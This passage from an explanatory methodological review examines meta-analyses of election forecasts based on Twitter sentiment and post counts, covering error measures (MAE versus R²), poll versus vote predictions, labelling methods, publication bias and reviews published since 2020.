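equivalent independent estimates = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

where n is the number of estimates, m is the number per study and c is the correlation between estimates from the same study. If each study supplied four and their correlation was 0.5, the 74 machine-learning estimates would be worth about 30 and the 30 word-list estimates about 12. The margin of error would grow to about 2.8 points, as large as the gap. The apparent benefit of adding structural features to machine-learned sentiment, 1.5 points, is within the margin of error even if all the estimates are independent.

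### Why MAE and R² disagree

The rankings by MAE and R² can both be correct because they come from different sets of results. Some researchers report MAE, some report R² or a correlation, and some report both. Word lists have 30 estimates of MAE and 14 of R², while machine-learned sentiment has 74 of MAE and 51 of R². If the studies that report R² cover different elections from those that report MAE, the methods can rank differently on the two measures.

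The measures also reward different things. When R² is a squared correlation, it ignores whether the forecast is at the right level, and it tends to be higher when the actual results vary widely. Here are two invented forecasts:

| | Actual votes | Forecast | MAE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six parties, word list | 40, 30, 15, 10, 3, 2 | 31, 25, 16, 12, 8, 8 | 4.7 | 0.998 |
| One candidate in five close districts, classifier | 48, 49, 50, 51, 52 | 50, 49, 49, 52, 50 | 1.2 | 0.15 |

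The word list puts the large parties far too low and the small ones too high, yet its R² is almost perfect because its shares rise almost linearly with the votes. The classifier's estimates are close in all five districts but don't show which one is best for the candidate. MAE is a better measure than R² of how well a method predicts vote shares.

### Forecasts of votes and forecasts of polls

The 2020 averages combine predictions of election results with predictions of opinion polls. Polls account for 69 of the 232 MAE estimates and 55 of the 205 R² estimates. The 2019 analysis excluded polls and had 161 MAE estimates and 149 R² estimates, close to the 163 and 150 in the 2020 version that don't involve polls.

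| Method, election results only | MAE | Number of estimates | R² | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 5.36 | 23 | 0.77 | 7 |
| Machine-learned sentiment | 3.73 | 46 | 0.60 | 26 |
| Structural features | 4.88 | 83 | 0.60 | 96 |
| Machine-learned sentiment and structural features | 2.09 | 8 | 0.82 | 3 |

For actual elections, the gap in error between word lists and machine learning is only 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.1. If the 2020 analysis includes the 23 word-list estimates from 2019 unchanged, the seven new ones must have an average error of about 10 points to raise the overall error to 6.43. A few very poor forecasts could therefore explain much of the larger gap.

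The figure of 2.14 for combined methods should also be read with caution. The number of estimates rose from eight to 20 between the two versions, so more than half of them probably concern polls rather than votes.

Some forecasts may count twice. The studies pooled in 2019 include Gayo-Avello's review as well as most of the studies that it summarises.

### Hand labels and automatic labels

Machine-learned sentiment is a broad category in both analyses. Skoric and colleagues defined it as any method that learns from training data, "labeled or unlabeled". It can include classifiers trained on hand labels, as in Ireland, and classifiers trained on emoticons, as in Marchetti-Bowick and Chambers' study of Obama's job approval. An average over the category cannot show which kind of label works better.

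In their discussion, Skoric and colleagues wrote that training a classifier on a small set of hand-labelled political posts gave much better predictions. This is plausible, because a classifier can learn campaign vocabulary that a general word list lacks, but they did not test it in their tables. They also listed Huberty's forecast among the machine-learning methods that seemed more successful, but Huberty's model used no sentiment labels and did worse than its baseline in 2012.

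Publication bias could widen the gap between word lists and machine learning. Researchers have little reason to publish a new classifier that fails, while word lists often appear in papers as the older method that a new classifier beats. Critics such as Metaxas and colleagues also chose word lists for their tests because earlier researchers had used them.

Comparisons within single elections avoid many of these problems, and sentiment does less well in them. In three of the studies described earlier, mention share can be compared with positive share from hand labels. These studies cover five elections: Germany in 2013, Ireland in 2011 and the Netherlands in 2011, 2012 and 2015. Positive share had the larger error in four of the five. In the 2020 meta-analysis, however, sentiment had a lower average error than structural features (4.40 points compared with 5.03). The most likely reason for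 the difference is that studies that measured sentiment and studies that counted interactions often covered different elections.

Error does not seem to depend on the type of voting system. It averaged 4.78 points under proportional representation and 4.27 under other systems, a gap within the margin of error. Many other differences between elections could still affect it, such as the number of parties and how much support changed since the last election.

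Neither version compares collection windows. The 2020 paper makes six comparisons: type of sentiment method, sentiment against structural features, outcome predicted, platform, level of democracy and electoral system. In 2019 the researchers acknowledged that they had been unable to examine timing systematically, although one of their own earlier studies had found that it affected forecast quality.

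### Reviews since 2020

Later reviewers broadly agree that Twitter forecasts are unreliable. *A Systematic Review of Predicting Elections Based On Social Media Data*, which covers work from 2008 to 2019, reports that post counts and sentiment on Twitter had little success and that regressions trained on polls did better. The fair comparison for these regressions, as for the Irish one, is with the polls themselves. According to Brito, Silva Filho and Adeodato (2023), nearly all earlier surveys concluded that forecasts based on post counts and sentiment did no better than chance.

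In the most recent review, *From Digital Data to Electoral Forecasts*, Maruyama and Digiampietri (2026) examined 80 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found no sign that forecasts from social media had overtaken polls. They give the average error in the earlier meta-analysis as 2.3 points, but this matches the 2019 figure for forecasts that combined sentiment with structural features. The average for all methods that year was 4.47 points.

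Maruyama and Digiampietri sorted the studies by data source and by approach, such as sentiment analysis or post counts. Their categories do not separate short windows from long ones or hand labels from automatic ones. They did not compare average errors between methods, because the studies covered 31 countries with different voting systems and measured success in different ways. For example, the mean absolute error for a two-candidate race is not comparable with the percentage of winners predicted in a multiparty election.

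Some studies could not have been included in such a comparison. Only 27 of the 80 reported an MAE, and 21 compared the forecast with the result in words or charts, without any numerical measure of error. "Accuracy" can also have two meanings within one study. In a case Maruyama and Digiampietri describe, it refers both to the share of posts a classifier labels correctly (92.9%) and to the share of states in which the forecast picks the winner (28 of 29).
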